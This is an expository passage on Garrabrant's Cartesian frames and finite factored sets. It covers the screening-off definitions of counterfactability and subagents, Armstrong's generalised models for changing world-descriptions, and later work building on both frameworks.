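X is counterfactable relative to W when X **screens off** its history from W, meaning that its history and W are orthogonal given X. Garrabrant uses the same idea for abstraction, where a simple description is a good substitute for a detailed one if it screens off the detailed one from everything the agent cares about.

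In the AXRP interview, he also used screening off to redefine subagents. C is a subagent of D if D screens off C from the world. For example, suppose the members of a committee debate in private and then publish a decision. If a member's opinions affect the world only through that decision, then once we know the decision, we learn nothing more about the world from those opinions, and the member is a subagent of the committee. A member who leaks the debate to a newspaper may not be a subagent, because their opinions can also affect the world through the leak.

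This definition translates the one for frames, with the world in place of the frame ⊥. Unlike the original, it treats C and the world symmetrically, and Garrabrant acknowledged that something may have been lost. It is also very permissive, because combining any two variables gives a "superagent" of both, even if they are unrelated, like the temperature in Oslo and a lottery number.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether one could restore the asymmetry by restricting which variables count as agents. Garrabrant saw no good reason to do so, and said he was more confused about how to define an agent than he had been before factored sets. He had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's predictions, but factored sets were supposed to remove such loops. He vaguely hoped to define agents instead as systems in which different notions of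 time conflict, using the order that results from conditioning on an event.

### Armstrong's generalised models

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took a different approach to the problem of changing descriptions. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* cover how to extend categories, especially moral ones, when someone's model of the world changes. One example is the shift from Aristotle's elements and natural motions to Newton's forces, and then to relativity and quantum mechanics. Another is the move from the ideal gas laws to a model of bouncing atoms.

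Cartesian frames suit the gas example better than the Aristotelian one. Their maps between levels of description require a function from detailed worlds to coarse worlds. A gas has one because the motion of the atoms determines the temperature. But nothing in Newton's theory corresponds exactly to an element's natural motion, so there is no obvious function from Newtonian worlds to Aristotelian ones. Using frames requires already knowing how the two descriptions correspond, and finding that correspondence is a large part of Armstrong's problem.

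The two projects also differ in purpose. Cartesian frames are used to compare what agents can do under different descriptions, while Armstrong wanted to know what happens to a concept such as honour when the description that gave it meaning changes.

### Later uses

Most of the work building on either framework comes from Garrabrant and his co-authors. Two works by other authors use Cartesian frames. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* bases its model of agents on them because a frame separates the agent from its environment while treating the agent as part of the world. Its main additions to the framework are the many-agent definitions of control described earlier.

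*Higher Dimension Cartesian Objects and Aligning Tiling* replaces the matrix with an array that can have more than two dimensions, to model worlds with several agents. It applies these arrays to AI systems that improve themselves or build successors. The arrays lack some of the properties of frames but are more like factored sets, since an array with one dimension each for Ann, Ben and the weather is the stall's three-factor model with labels.

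The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues proposed several applications in philosophy, not all of which appear to have been carried out. One is to the study of how languages come to build complex meanings out of simpler ones. Some existing models of this process use several simple agents that develop a signalling system together, and the paper suggests using subagents to justify treating such a group as a single learner. It also raises the question of how far a group can tolerate members whose values differ from its own.

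The clearest use of factored sets is Mayer's toy example of inferring causal direction. *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?* asks whether an algorithm based on factored sets could learn about objects and physics from video, or find the concepts inside a language model, but it contains no result.

Garrabrant also presented factored sets at the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, but no later result in category theory appears to depend on either framework. In May 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's topic page on factored sets was still a stub, and its newest listed posts were about three years old.
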